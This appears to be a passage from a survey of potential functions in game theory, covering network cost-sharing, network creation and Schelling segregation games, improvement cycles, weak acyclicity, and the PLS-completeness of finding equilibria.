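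- On a ring with a common destination, the triangle's ratio of 4/3 is the worst possible. *Improved bounds on equilibria solutions in the network design game* proves this, but its bound for the minimiser of the potential is 2. Comparing the minimiser with the optimum is therefore not always enough to find the price of stability.

There is also some evidence for a constant bound whenever agents share a destination. *Improved bounds on the price of stability in network cost sharing* defines a weaker kind of stability, which every equilibrium satisfies, and proves that the best arrangement of this kind costs at most a constant times the optimum. The paper concludes that existing methods for constructing bad examples cannot produce an unbounded ratio.

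### Meeting at an exchange point

Internet providers often connect at exchange points, which are facilities where they can pass traffic directly to one another. Anshelevich and Zhu (2020), in *Forming better stable solutions in Group Formation Games*, model the choice of facility as a game. Each agent joins at most one facility and pays a connection cost that depends on the agent and the facility. If two agents do not join the same facility, each pays a separation cost, which is the same for both.

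When facilities are free to run, the potential is

Φ = all connection costs + the separation cost of each separated pair, counted once.

Φ is an exact potential because it is the sum of the agents' own terms and symmetric terms for pairs. Total cost counts each agent's own term once and each pair's term twice, so it lies between Φ and 2Φ. By the same chain of inequalities as before, the price of stability is at most 2.

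A game with one facility and two agents shows that this bound is tight. Agent 1 can join the facility for free, agent 2 must pay 1.02 to join, and each pays 1 if they are separated. Agent 2 prefers to stay away, so every equilibrium has a total cost of 2, although the total would be 1.02 if both joined. The worst equilibrium can cost more than the optimum by any factor. If both agents can join for free but neither has done so, neither gains by joining alone, and they pay a total of 2 when they could pay nothing.

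Suppose next that the users of each open facility must cover its running cost through fees. The game no longer has a potential, because an agent may leave to avoid a fee even though its departure raises the cost to everyone else. Anshelevich and Zhu still prove the same bound of 2 by letting groups move together. They add the running costs of open facilities to Φ and start from the optimum. An agent's limit is how much its cost, excluding fees, would rise if it took its next best option. It would pay a fee up to this limit even if it expected to pay none elsewhere.

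1. Agents switch to other open facilities, or leave, whenever this lowers their costs before fees. Each such move lowers Φ.
2. If the limits of a facility's users add up to less than its running cost, the facility closes and its users all take their next best options.
3. The process repeats until neither step is possible. Every remaining facility can then cover its running cost without charging any user more than its limit.

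Closing a facility also lowers Φ, because the running cost saved is larger than the sum of the users' limits, and the rest of Φ rises by no more than that sum. This bound holds because each user's limit includes the cost of separation from all the others, so the sum counts each pair of users twice, whereas Φ counts a separated pair only once. The process therefore ends at a stable arrangement whose Φ is no higher than at the optimum and whose total cost is at most twice the optimum.

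Payments can improve the outcome further. In the example with two agents, agent 1 would pay agent 2 the 0.02 it needs to join. Anshelevich and Zhu prove that payments of this kind can always stabilise the optimum, with no agent paying another more than their separation cost. If a central coordinator provides the money instead, the total needed is at most 1 − (2/5)*P* times the optimal cost, where *P* is the game's price of stability, or a fifth of the optimal cost when *P* is 2.

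### When agents choose their own links

In network formation games, each agent is a node that chooses which links to send to other agents. Betancourt calls the payoffs conservative if they pass the two-link test for an exact potential. The test requires that when two links change, the changes in the movers' payoffs add up to the same total whichever link changes first. The name comes from conservative vector fields, each of which is the gradient of a single function.

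The test holds automatically when one agent controls both links, since the total is then that agent's payoff at the end minus its payoff at the start. When different agents control them, the test requires the first link to change the second link's value to its sender by exactly as much as the second link changes the first link's value to its sender. Either link may be worth different amounts to the two agents.

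Suppose a link costs its sender 1, and each of two agents, A and B, gains 3 if they link to each other. The first link raises its sender's cost by 1 and the second lowers its sender's cost by 2, so the changes add up to −1 in either order. If B gains only 2 from the mutual link, the total is 0 when A links first and −1 when B does, so there is no exact potential. The game still has a weighted potential, because doubling A's changes and tripling B's makes the total −1 in both orders.

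Betancourt also extends the result to sets of links, called structures. Any agent's utility can be written in exactly one way as a sum of the values it assigns to the structures in the network. The game has an exact potential if and only if all agents who send a link in a structure assign it the same value. Other agents may value it differently, because they cannot create or destroy it. For example, if A, B and C link to one another in a circle, all three must value the circle equally, but D can value it differently.

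As in the hedonic games where sets of agents have values, the potential subtracts each structure's common value only once, so its minimiser may have too few links. Suppose a link costs 1 and a mutual link is worth 1.5 to each agent. For two agents, Φ is 0 with no links and 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 with both links, so the empty network minimises Φ. The network with both links is also an equilibrium, and it leaves each agent better off by 0.5.

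### Paying for links and for distance

In a network creation game, agents buy links for α each and want to be close to everyone else. Anyone can use a link in either direction, whoever paid for it. In the sum version, an agent's cost is α times the number of links it buys plus its distances to all other agents. In the max version, only the distance to the farthest agent counts. Distances depend on everyone's links, so the potential cannot include them as a separate term for each agent, as it can include the length of each agent's own route in the cost-sharing game.

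The sum version fails the two-link test for four agents in a row, numbered 1 to 4. Agent 1's distances to the others are 1, 2 and 3. A link to agent 3 would reduce them to 1, 1 and 2, a saving of 2. If agent 2 has already bought a link to agent 4, the saving is only 1, because agent 1 can already reach agent 4 in two steps. Agent 2's link saves agent 2 exactly 1 whether or not agent 1 buys its own. Because only agent 1's saving depends on the other agent's link, there is no exact potential.

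Weaker potentials exist if agents can only swap links and the network starts as a tree. In this swap game, an agent replaces its link to one neighbour with a link to another agent, so the number of links never changes and their price doesn't matter. *On Dynamics in Selfish Network Creation* (Kawald and Lenzner, 2012) cites Lenzner's earlier proof that total cost is an ordinal potential in the sum version.

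This is because removing a link splits a tree into two parts. Suppose agent *v* replaces its link to *u* with a link to *w*. Let *A* be the part that contains *v*, and *B* the part that contains *u* and *w*. Distances within each part stay the same, and every path from *A* to *B* runs through *v* both before and after the swap. The swap therefore changes the total distance to the agents in *B* by the same amount for every agent in *A*, including *v*. Each of these distances counts towards the costs of the agents at both ends, so if *A* contains *m* agents, total cost changes by 2*m* times the change in *v*'s cost.

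For example, if agent 1 in a row of four swaps its link from agent 2 to agent 3, its cost falls from 6 to 5 and total cost falls from 20 to 18. The row becomes a star, in which one agent has a link to each of the others. Stars are the only stable trees in this version.

In the max version, a swap can raise the costs of agents in *B*, so Kawald and Lenzner use the list of all agents' costs from highest to lowest as the potential, which also works for households who mind only their most different neighbour. If *v* gains, its farthest agent must have been in *B*, and everyone in *A* gets closer to the farthest agent in *B*, so all costs in *A* fall. If the cost of an agent *y* in *B* rises, its farthest agent is now some *x* in *A*. Kawald and Lenzner show that *y*'s new cost is still lower than *x*'s old one, so the list drops in rank for the same reason as with the households.

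Both potentials also work if each link has an owner and only the owner may swap it, since this merely rules out some moves.

If a network contains a cycle of links, removing a link may not split the network into parts, and the argument no longer holds. Kawald and Lenzner give an improvement cycle for the max version in which only three agents move. Two links join these agents in a row, *a*–*b*–*c*, within a larger network. Agent *a* lowers its cost from 3 to 2 by swapping its link from *b* to *c*, which makes the row *b*–*c*–*a*. Agent *b* is now in *a*'s original position and makes the same kind of swap. Agent *c* then does the same, which restores the original network. Only one agent can gain at each step, so choosing who moves next cannot prevent the cycle. When links have owners, improvement cycles are possible in networks with just one more link than a tree.

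Letting agents buy and delete links does not guarantee a potential function. Kawald and Lenzner found cycles in both the sum and the max versions, even when every agent makes its best possible move. Cycles also occur when a link needs the consent of both its ends and they split its price equally. Equal sharing guarantees a potential in the network design game because an agent's payment depends only on the number of users of each edge, but here agents also want to reduce their distances to others, which sharing the price does not change. In Kawald and Lenzner's simulations, however, play settled quickly, which suggests that cycles occur only in a few unusual networks.

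Later variants also have improvement cycles. In *Network Creation Games with 2-Neighborhood Maximization* (2025), agents want many others within two steps, and there is an improvement cycle that uses only swaps, so it exists at every link price. In *The Price of Universal Temporal Reachability* (Bui-Xuan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), agents choose when each link is active, and a message must pass through links at strictly increasing times. When α is at least 3, three agents can repeat a cycle of six best-response moves in which they add and drop their links to a common target.

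Without a potential to minimise, researchers have had to judge the quality of equilibria from the shape of the networks. Bui-Xuan and colleagues recount that, in the original sum version, an equilibrium that is a tree costs at most five times the optimum, and every equilibrium is a tree if α is more than twice the number of agents. For the max version, *The price of anarchy in the max-distance network creation game* (2026) shows that the ratio of the worst equilibrium's cost to the optimum has no constant upper bound, although it grows more slowly than any fixed power of the number of agents.

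Convergence can also be proved without a potential if the agent who moves is chosen at random. In *A Model for Social Network Formation*, Celis and Mousavifar (2015) study agents who pay for one-way links and gain from every agent they can reach along them. In each round, one possible link is picked at random, and its sender adds or cuts it if that is beneficial. Celis and Mousavifar construct a finite sequence of such changes from any starting network to a stable one. There are finitely many networks, so random play will eventually follow one of these sequences to its end. The proof does not rule out infinite sequences of improving changes, as a potential would.

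## Games with no potential, and games with no equilibrium

A proof based on a potential function can fail because its author chose the wrong function, because no function would work, or because the game has no equilibrium. If a game has no equilibrium, every arrangement has an improving move, so agents can keep moving until they return to an earlier arrangement. This improvement cycle rules out every potential. But a game with an improvement cycle can still have an equilibrium, and the failure of one function does not rule out a potential of another form.

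### One function fails and another works

Kanellopoulos, Kyropoulou and Voudouris (2020), in *Modified Schelling Games*, change the usual utility slightly by dividing an agent's number of like neighbours by one more than its total number of neighbours. If all of an agent's neighbours are like it, its utility is ½ with one neighbour and ⅔ with two. Agents therefore prefer a larger group of their own type to a smaller one, whereas agents who care only about the share of like neighbours do not.

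With this utility, agents can gain by jumping even when they all belong to the same type. If we define cost as 1 minus utility, an agent with *x* neighbours has a cost of 1/(*x* + 1). Suppose three agents occupy a row of three nodes, and elsewhere three more agents, all neighbours of one another, surround an empty node. The agent in the middle of the row can lower its cost from ⅓ to ¼ by jumping to the empty node. This leaves the other two agents in the row with no neighbours, which raises their costs from ½ to 1. Total cost rises from 2⅓ to 3, so it is not a potential.

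The number of edges with an empty end is a potential, however, because these agents only want as many neighbours as possible. In the example, the number of edges with agents at both ends rises from five to six, so the number with an empty end falls by one. Minimising this potential can still produce a suboptimal outcome. Kanellopoulos and colleagues give games that have a single equilibrium and whose best possible total utility is close to 15/14 times the total utility at that equilibrium.

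### Two agents and three nodes

With two types, the modified game can have an improvement cycle, which rules out any potential function. In an example from Kanellopoulos and colleagues, two red agents, *i* and *j*, move between three nodes. Nodes A and B are neighbours, and the agents at all the surrounding nodes do not move during the cycle.

| Node | Surrounding agents | Red agent's utility there |
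|---|---|---|
| A | 1 red, 1 blue | 1/3, or 1/2 if the other red agent is at B |
| B | 34 red, 65 blue | 34/100, or 35/101 if the other red agent is at A |
| C | 49 red, 50 blue | 49/100 |

At the start, *i* is at A and *j* is at C.

1. *i* jumps to B and raises its utility from 1/3 to 34/100.
2. A now has an extra red neighbour, so *j* jumps there and raises its utility from 49/100 to 1/2.
3. *i* jumps to C and raises its utility from 35/101 to 49/100.

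The two agents have now traded places. Three more jumps with their roles reversed restore the original arrangement.

The cycle is possible because A has few neighbours and B has many. When *i* is at B, it raises the utility available at A from 1/3 to 1/2. When *j* is at A, it raises *i*'s utility at B by less than 0.01. So *i*'s presence at B draws *j* to A, but *j*'s arrival doesn't raise *i*'s utility enough to keep *i* at B.

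One agent always gains by jumping to the third node, whichever two of the three nodes the agents occupy. If all the other agents were stubborn and no other node were empty, the game would have no equilibrium. In the actual game, the surrounding agents can move too, and they might settle into a stable arrangement. Kanellopoulos and colleagues leave open whether every modified game with two or more types has an equilibrium.

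### Agents who prefer a particular mix

Friedrich and colleagues study the jump version of the game in which agents want their own type to make up a share Λ of their neighbourhood, counting themselves. Agents get no utility unless they have a neighbour of the other type. The game has improvement cycles for every value of Λ. When Λ is ½, a cycle can occur on a regular graph with only one empty node. This cycle takes six jumps, in which a red agent and a blue agent each visit the same three nodes.

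On a regular graph of degree δ with one empty node, an equilibrium still exists if Λ is at least ½ and at least δ agents are red. Friedrich and colleagues start from an arrangement in which only red agents surround the empty node. A red agent that jumped there would have no blue neighbours and a utility of zero. A blue agent would have only red neighbours and so the lowest utility above zero. It therefore gains only if it had no red neighbours before. After it jumps, only blue agents surround the node it left, and the same argument applies with the colours reversed. Each jump reduces the number of agents with no neighbours of the other colour, so the jumps must end. This number acts as a potential for the arrangements reachable from the chosen start, even if the game as a whole has none.

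On a ring with one empty node and Λ equal to ½, the same number is a potential for the whole game. An agent next to the empty node has only one neighbour. If that neighbour is unlike it, its share is ½ and it cannot do better. Every other agent has two neighbours and would still have two after a jump, so it cannot reach ½. If at least one of its neighbours is unlike it, its share is ⅓ or ⅔, which it values equally, so it has no reason to move. So the only agents who jump are those without an unlike neighbour. Each of them gains one by jumping, and no other agent loses one when it leaves.

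A ring with two empty nodes may have no equilibrium. Suppose two red agents and one blue agent live on a ring of five nodes, and Λ is at least ½. If the blue agent is between the two red ones, its share is ⅓, so it jumps to a node with only one red neighbour, where its share is ½. The red agent it left now has no neighbours and a utility of zero, so it jumps to the blue agent's other side. The blue agent is again between two red ones, and the moves repeat, as with the pursuer and the evader. No other arrangement is stable either, because a red agent who is not next to the blue one always has room to join it.

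### Two trees and a ring without an equilibrium

Agents who simply want the largest possible share of like neighbours can also lack an equilibrium. Elkind and colleagues prove this for five red and five blue agents who jump on a tree with eleven nodes. The root's only neighbour is a hub. The hub has three other neighbours, the branch nodes, and each branch node has two leaves. One node is always empty, and some agent always gains by jumping to it:

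- If the root is empty, suppose the agent at the hub is red. The other four red agents live in three branches, each consisting of a branch node and its two leaves. Four red agents cannot fill whole branches of three nodes, so some branch holds both colours, and a red agent in it has a blue neighbour. At the root, that agent's only neighbour would be red.
- If the hub is empty, suppose the agent at the root is red. It has no neighbours, so it gains by jumping to the hub if any branch node holds a red agent. If none does, the other four red agents are on leaves next to blue agents. Any of them gains by jumping to the hub, next to the red agent at the root.
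- If a branch node is empty, the agents on its two leaves have no neighbours. If they belong to the same type, either of them gains by jumping to the branch node. If they belong to different types, one of them matches the agent at the hub, and that agent gains by jumping to the branch node.
- If a leaf is empty, suppose the agent at the branch node beside it is red. Any other red agent with a blue neighbour gains by jumping to the leaf.

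In the last case, there is always such a red agent. If the hub holds a blue agent, any red agent on another branch node is next to the hub. If no other branch node holds a red agent, at least two of the remaining four red agents must be on leaves next to blue agents. If the hub holds a red agent, either that agent has a blue neighbour, or the hub, the root and the three branch nodes hold all five red agents, and the red agents at the other two branch nodes have blue agents on neighbouring leaves.

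Agarwal and colleagues found a swap game with no equilibrium on the same tree without its root. Five red and five blue agents fill the ten nodes. At least two branch nodes must hold agents of the same type, say red. If each of these two nodes has a blue leaf, the red agent at one can swap with a blue agent on a leaf of the other. The red agent's only neighbour is then red, and the blue agent gets its first blue neighbour, so both gain.

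Therefore, in an equilibrium, one of these two branch nodes has two red leaves. The two branch nodes and those leaves hold four of the five red agents, so the second branch node has at least one blue leaf. If the hub is blue, the red agent on the first branch node can swap with the blue agent on that leaf. This raises the red agent's share from ⅔ to 1 and the blue agent's from 0 to ⅓. If the hub is red, it holds the fifth red agent, so the third branch node is blue. The red agent at the hub can then swap with the same blue agent for the same gains, so no arrangement is stable.

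Both proofs rely on leaves, where one like neighbour gives an agent the highest possible share. A ring has no leaves, but Bilò and colleagues show that a swap game on a ring of six nodes can lack an equilibrium if agents want a particular mix and Λ is above ½. Their example has three agents of each colour. If each colour forms a single block, the agent in the middle of each block has no unlike neighbours and a utility of zero. Both middle agents gain by swapping places, which gives each a share of ⅓. In every other arrangement, some red agent and blue agent are neighbours with a share of ⅓ each. Swapping raises both shares to ⅔, which they prefer because Λ is above ½.

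When Λ is at most ½, a potential exists on every ring, so ½ is the exact threshold for the existence of an equilibrium on rings. On irregular graphs, agents may be able to cycle even when Λ is ½. Bilò and colleagues give a cycle of eight improving swaps on a graph that also has a stable arrangement.

### Weak acyclicity

In a game with improvement cycles, agents may still reach an equilibrium, depending on which improving moves they make. A game is weakly acyclic if, from every arrangement, at least one sequence of improving moves leads to an equilibrium. The finite improvement property is stronger because it requires every sequence of improving moves to end.

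For example, suppose a rebel and a conformist share an edge, and the rebel has a third action that the conformist lacks. The two agents can still cycle through the first two actions forever. But whenever their actions match, the rebel can also switch to the third action, which the conformist can't match, so neither gains by moving again. If agents choose at random among their improving moves, the rebel will eventually make this switch. Celis and Mousavifar's argument about network formation shows that random improving moves eventually lead to an equilibrium in any weakly acyclic game with finitely many arrangements.

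Milchtaich (2026), in *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games*, proves that a game is weakly acyclic if and only if it has a weak potential. If the weak potential is to be minimised, every arrangement that is not an equilibrium has at least one improving move that lowers it, so the lemma about minimisers still holds. But other improving moves may raise the weak potential, so its existence does not guarantee that agents settle.

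One weak potential is the length of the shortest sequence of improving moves to an equilibrium; the corresponding ordinary potential was the length of the longest. In the example, the shortest length is 0 when the rebel chooses the third action, 1 when the two agents' actions match, and 2 when the rebel chooses one of the first two actions and the conformist chooses the other. If the rebel responds to a match by switching to the other of the first two actions, the shortest length rises from 1 to 2.

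Weak acyclicity is also equivalent to the existence of what Milchtaich calls an acyclic priority rule. Such a rule makes cycles impossible by forbidding some improving moves, but always allows at least one improving move if any exist. In the example, the rule could require the rebel to choose the third action whenever it moves.

Milchtaich recounts an earlier result that a game is weakly acyclic if it has exactly one equilibrium no matter how we shorten the agents' lists of actions. Having at least one equilibrium under every such restriction is not enough. Requiring exactly one is sufficient but not necessary, because the game between the rebel and the conformist is weakly acyclic but has no equilibrium if we remove the third action.

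Schelling games can lack even weak acyclicity. When agents swap and there are two types, Echzell and colleagues construct a graph for every threshold τ above ½ on which agents can get caught in a cycle with only one improving swap at each step. The cycle involves two blue agents, *a* and *b*, and two red ones, *c* and *d*, who live among large groups of content agents. With a threshold of 0.6, their shares of like neighbours can change as follows:

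| Swap | Blue agent's share | Red agent's share |
|---|---|---|
| *a* and *d* | 0.333 → 0.45 | 0.55 → 0.667 |
| *a* and *c* | 0.45 → 0.475 | 0.525 → 0.55 |
| *b* and *d* | 0.55 → 0.667 | 0.333 → 0.45 |
| *a* and *d* | 0.475 → 0.5 | 0.45 → 0.5 |

The fourth swap restores the original pattern of colours, but the two agents of each colour have exchanged places. In each of the first three swaps, one of the agents swapping already has more than half its neighbours like itself. With a threshold of ½ or less, that agent would be content and would refuse to swap, which is why such cycles are impossible for two types of tolerant agents.

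With more than two types, tolerance no longer prevents these traps. Echzell and colleagues construct one for every threshold between 0 and 1, whether agents compare their own type with all other types combined or only with the largest other group nearby. Agents who start in the cycle never reach an equilibrium, even if the game has one.

### Building an equilibrium directly

If a game has no potential, one can still prove that an equilibrium exists by describing a stable arrangement. Friedrich and colleagues do this for jumping agents who want a particular mix, whatever the value of Λ. Suppose a graph has a set of nodes, no two of which are neighbours, with room for all the blue agents and all the empty nodes. The blue agents take the nodes they like best in this set, the rest of the set stays empty, and the red agents go everywhere else. A red agent who jumped would have no blue neighbours,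 and so a utility of zero. Blue agents have only red neighbours wherever they are in the set, and they already have the best places, so they gain nothing by jumping. This construction is not possible on the five-node ring that has no equilibrium, because it needs three nodes of which no two are neighbours, and the ring has at most two.

Narayanan and colleagues take a similar approach to prove that variety-seeking agents have an equilibrium on trees, cylinders and grids with opposite borders joined. They use two conditions, each of which makes an arrangement stable:

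- Every agent has an unlike neighbour, and no empty node has more than one type around it. A jump then gives a utility of at most 1, which every agent already has.
- Only red agents surround the empty nodes, and every agent who is not red has an unlike neighbour. A red agent would get no utility from a jump, and the others would get at most 1.

On a tree with any number of empty nodes, they choose a node of degree one as the root and proceed as follows:

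1. Remove leaves other than the root until the tree has one more node than there are agents.
2. Leave the root empty and place the agents level by level, as for difference-seeking agents. The root's only neighbour is then red, and every agent who is not red has an unlike neighbour.
3. Put the removed nodes back, still empty. Some of them may be next to agents who are not red. Move red agents without unlike neighbours into these nodes until either the agents or the nodes run out.

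The arrangement meets the first condition if the agents run out first, and the second if the nodes do. Each red agent that moves leaves only red neighbours behind, so nobody loses utility.

On a cylinder, the placement depends on how many agents the largest type has. In the simplest case, no two agents share a type and there are fewer agents than nodes in one ring. The agents occupy consecutive nodes of that ring, so those at the two ends have a utility of 1 and the others have 2. An empty node is next to two types only if it is the single gap between the two end agents. Neither end agent would gain by moving into the gap, because its only neighbour there would be the other end agent.

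### Why no general test is likely

These constructions cover particular families of graphs. Deciding whether a given game has an equilibrium is NP-hard for both swaps and jumps, so an efficient test for all graphs is unlikely to exist. Such a test could be used to efficiently solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

Elkind and colleagues proved this for jumps when some agents are stubborn. They show how to turn the clique problem into a question about equilibria. The clique problem asks whether a graph contains a given number of nodes that are all neighbours of one another, and it is NP-hard. To test a graph for a clique of five nodes, their method builds a game with five red agents who can move and many stubborn agents. The red agents can go to three areas:

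- The first area is the graph itself, with three stubborn blue agents next to every node. If the red agents occupy a clique, each has four like neighbours out of seven, a share of about 0.57. If they are all in the graph but not on a clique, at least one of them has a share of at most ½.
- The second area has three empty nodes, each next to 11 red and 9 blue stubborn agents. A red agent there has a share of 0.55.
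- The third area has three empty nodes on which two agents can never settle. As in the modified game, one of them always gains by jumping to the node that is left, with shares that rise from 1/3 to 41/121, from 42/122 to 5/12, and from 5/12 to 1/2.

If the graph has a clique of five nodes, the red agents can settle there, because none of them would get a larger share at any other node. If the graph has no such clique, any equilibrium would need three red agents in the second area and two in the third, but the two in the third cannot settle. The game therefore has an equilibrium exactly when the graph has such a clique. Agarwal and colleagues prove the corresponding result for swaps, using their ten-node tree as the part of the graph where agents cannot settle.

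Both proofs depend on stubborn agents. *Equilibria in Schelling Games* (Kreisel, Boehmer and colleagues, 2022) removes this limitation by converting games with stubborn agents into games where everyone can move, without changing whether an equilibrium exists. Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is therefore NP-hard for both swaps and jumps, even when there are only two types and every agent wants the largest possible share of neighbours of its own type. On trees, Elkind and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for jumps when the number of types is fixed.

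Even if an equilibrium exists, agents may not be able to reach it. For jumping agents who want a particular mix, Friedrich and colleagues prove that it is also NP-hard to decide whether any sequence of improving moves leads from a given arrangement to an equilibrium.

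## How many moves it takes, and when finding an equilibrium is hard

A potential function guarantees that agents eventually run out of improving moves, but they may make a very large number of them first. Bounding that number also requires knowing how much each move lowers the potential. If the highest and lowest values of the potential differ by *R*, and every improving move lowers it by at least *d*, then agents can make at most *R*/*d* moves. For agents who share a location, this calculation gives a bound proportional to n³ log *q*.

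### Counting unlike edges

The same calculation bounded the number of improving swaps on an almost regular graph by *m*, the number of edges. On a regular graph, each swap removes at least two unlike edges, which halves the bound.

For jumps, the smallest drop in the potential depends on the weight *c* of an edge with an empty end. Suppose every node has Δ neighbours and the threshold is at most 2/Δ. A mover who gains a like neighbour lowers the potential by at least *c* − (1 − *c*)(Δ − 1), and one who only loses unlike neighbours lowers it by at least 1 − *c*. With *c* = Δ/(Δ + 1), both amounts are 1/(Δ + 1). No edge weighs more than 1, so agents make at most (Δ + 1)*m* jumps. On a ring, this gives the familiar weight of ⅔ and a bound of 3*m*.

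Echzell and colleagues compared bounds of this kind with simulations. They used random graphs and grids with opposite borders joined, with eight neighbours per node in both. The largest had 90,000 nodes and 360,000 edges. Each simulation had two types of agent in equal numbers and a threshold of ¼, and they used 100 random starting arrangements for each graph size. Discontent agents took turns in random order, and each made the first improving move it found.

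The number of moves grew in proportion to *m* for both swaps and jumps. In the largest swap games, about half the edges are unlike at the start, so the agents can make at most about 90,000 swaps. The agents settled faster on the random graphs than on the grids, although the bound is the same for both.

### When edges have weights

The max-cut game's potential is the total weight of the edges within the two sides. If every edge has weight 1, there are again at most *m* moves. If the weights instead double from edge to edge (1, 2, 4 and so on), the potential can be as high as 2ᵐ − 1, but an agent whose only edge has weight 1 lowers it by 1 when it switches. For ten agents who are all neighbours, *m* is 45 and this maximum is about 35 trillion.

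The agents need far fewer moves. Each edge outweighs all the lighter ones together, so an agent switches only if the neighbour on its heaviest edge is on the same side. It then stays put until that neighbour switches, so it switches at most once more than the neighbour does. Following heaviest edges eventually leads to two agents who share the same heaviest edge, and together these two make at most one switch. The total for *n* agents is therefore at most n(n − 1)/2, which is 45 for the ten agents.

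Scheder and Tantow (2025) point out in *Lexicographic PLS-complete problems* that even the global minimum is easy to find with these weights. One goes through the edges from heaviest to lightest and requires each to cross the cut, unless this contradicts the earlier requirements.

Long sequences of moves need heavy weights that almost cancel, so that a light edge can determine an agent's move. *Superpolynomial smoothed complexity of 3-FLIP in Local Max-Cut* (Michel and Scott, 2023) builds such a graph from levels of eight agents in a row, with a single pair of agents at the bottom. Weights within a level are eight times those in the level below. A few edges have negative weights, which reward two agents for being on the same side.

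When the first agent in a level switches, the second follows at once, and its move starts a run of the level below. The third agent has equally heavy edges to the second and the fourth, which now pull it in opposite directions. An edge of weight 1 to the last agent in the level below breaks the tie and keeps the third agent in place until that last agent has switched. The third agent then switches, lowering the potential by just 1. The fifth and seventh agents wait in the same way, so each run of a level includes three runs of the level below.

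With ten levels above the bottom pair, the graph has 84 agents and 133 edges, and the sequence takes 354,290 moves. With twenty levels, the graph has 164 agents and the sequence takes about 21 billion moves. Only one agent can improve at each step, so choosing who moves cannot shorten the sequence. Each agent has at most four neighbours. Michel and Scott recall that if each agent has at most three, the number of moves is polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of agents.

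### The class PLS

Even if improving moves take very long to reach an equilibrium, there could be a quicker way to find one, as there is with doubling weights. Complexity theory suggests that no quick method works for every max-cut game. The relevant class of problems is PLS (polynomial local search), which Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis introduced in 1988.

In a PLS problem, every candidate solution has a value and a short list of neighbouring solutions. A computer can quickly produce a first candidate, work out its value and list its neighbours. The task is to find a candidate with no better neighbour. In a game whose potential is easy to compute, the candidates are the arrangements, each one's value is its potential, and neighbouring arrangements are one move apart.

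A solution always exists, for the same reason as in the lemma about minimisers, but it may be hard to find. A problem is PLS-complete if it is in PLS and a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in the class. The first PLS-complete problem concerned circuits that turn a string of bits into a number. In its minimising form, the task is to find a string whose number cannot be lowered by flipping a single bit.

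Schäffer and Yannakakis proved that finding an equilibrium of the max-cut game is PLS-complete when edges can have any weights. Michel and Scott note that this remains true even if no agent has more than five neighbours. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar proved that finding an equilibrium is also PLS-complete in congestion games where agents choose routes through a network. Both kinds of game always have an equilibrium, but no known polynomial-time method always finds one.

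Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothed Complexity of SWAP in Local Graph Partitioning*, discuss a weighted relative of the segregation game. Agents from two groups of equal size occupy the nodes of a graph, and two agents swap places if this lowers the total weight of the edges between the groups. One of the two may end up worse off, so this rule allows more swaps than a rule that requires both to gain. Finding an arrangement with no such swap is PLS-complete, and swapping can take exponentially many steps to end.

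The same difficulty can arise without a graph. In Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues' *Compensation Design* (2026), content creators decide whether to join a platform with budget *B*. The platform values a set *S* of members at v(*S*), and it pays each member *B* times the share of this value that would be lost if the member left. A creator with cost *k* gains by joining exactly when the new value, multiplied by 1 − k/B, exceeds the old one. The product of v(*S*) and every member's factor 1 − k/B, with its sign reversed, is therefore an ordinal potential. Improving moves can still take exponentially long to reach an equilibrium, and finding one is PLS-complete.

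Letting agents randomise does not seem to make equilibria easy to find. Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan (2026), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games*, study mixed equilibria in two settings. In the first, agents choose routes, and the delay on each edge is proportional to its number of users. In the second, each agent has two actions, and the two agents joined by an edge always get the same payoff from it. In both settings, finding an equilibrium of either kind, mixed or pure, is CLS-complete. The class CLS is the overlap between PLS and PPAD, the class that captures the search for mixed equilibria in general games. Computer scientists know no polynomial-time method for CLS-complete problems either.

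### Finding an equilibrium and finding the global minimum

An arrangement with the lowest potential is an equilibrium, but finding one can be much harder than finding just any equilibrium. If every edge in the max-cut game has weight 1, agents reach an equilibrium in at most *m* moves. Finding the global minimum is still NP-hard, because it amounts to finding the largest cut.

Segregation games have the same gap. When two types with equal numbers of agents fill a graph, the arrangement with the fewest unlike edges divides the nodes into equal halves with as few edges as possible between them. Finding this division is NP-hard. Echzell and colleagues use this to prove that, for very demanding agents, minimising the number of discontent agents is NP-hard. They replace each node with a large clique, in which one agent of the wrong type would make everyone discontent. The best arrangement therefore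 fills each clique with one type, and only the agents at the ends of unlike edges between cliques are discontent.

The difficulty can also depend on the number of types. Echzell and colleagues consider a graph made of separate rings, with a threshold above ½, so that one unlike neighbour makes an agent discontent. With two types, everyone can be content if some of the rings have lengths that add up to the number of red agents, which a computer can check in time proportional to n². With many types, making everyone content may require sorting the rings into groups of three with equal total lengths, which is NP-hard. Yet improving swaps on the same rings reach an equilibrium after at most *m*/2 moves.

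In some congestion games, by contrast, the global minimum is easy to find. Suppose all agents travel between the same two nodes, and the delay on an edge never falls as more agents use it. Fabrikant and colleagues replace each edge with parallel copies that can carry one agent each. The first copy has the delay that a single user of the edge would face, the second has the delay that each of two users would face, and so on. Sending all the agents through this new network with the least total delay fills the copies with shorter delays first, so the total equals Rosenthal's potential. Standard methods for network flows find this minimum in polynomial time.

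### Ignoring small gains

If agents in a game with an exact potential move only when they gain more than ε, they make at most *R*/ε moves. This guarantee is weak when edge weights differ greatly. If ε is *R*/100, the agents stop within 100 moves, but those whose edges are all light may never move, however badly they are placed. A fairer rule for such games lets an agent move when it can cut its own cost by at least a fraction ε, such as 10 per cent.

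Chien and Sinclair (2007), in *Convergence to Approximate Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*, studied a rule under which the agent that can cut its cost by the largest share moves at each step. They showed that agents following this rule quickly reach an approximate equilibrium under two conditions. All agents must have the same routes to choose from, and each edge must satisfy a bounded-jump condition, meaning that one extra user multiplies its delay by at most a factor *b*. If delay is proportional to the number of users, *b* is 2, because the largest relative increase is from one user to two.

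The proof shows that every such move lowers Rosenthal's potential Φ by a fixed share of its value:

1. If delays never fall with use, Φ is at most the total cost. With *n* agents, the agent with the highest cost, *h*, therefore pays at least Φ/n.
2. Suppose agent *i* moves. If *h* had taken *i*'s new route instead, it would have met at most one more user on each edge than *i* does, so it would have paid at most *b* times *i*'s new cost.
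3. Since *i* was chosen to move, *h* could not have cut its cost by a larger share. So *i*'s old cost was at least 1/*b* of *h*'s, and hence at least Φ/(bn).
4. Agent *i* saves at least a share ε of its old cost, so Φ falls by at least ε/(bn) of its value.

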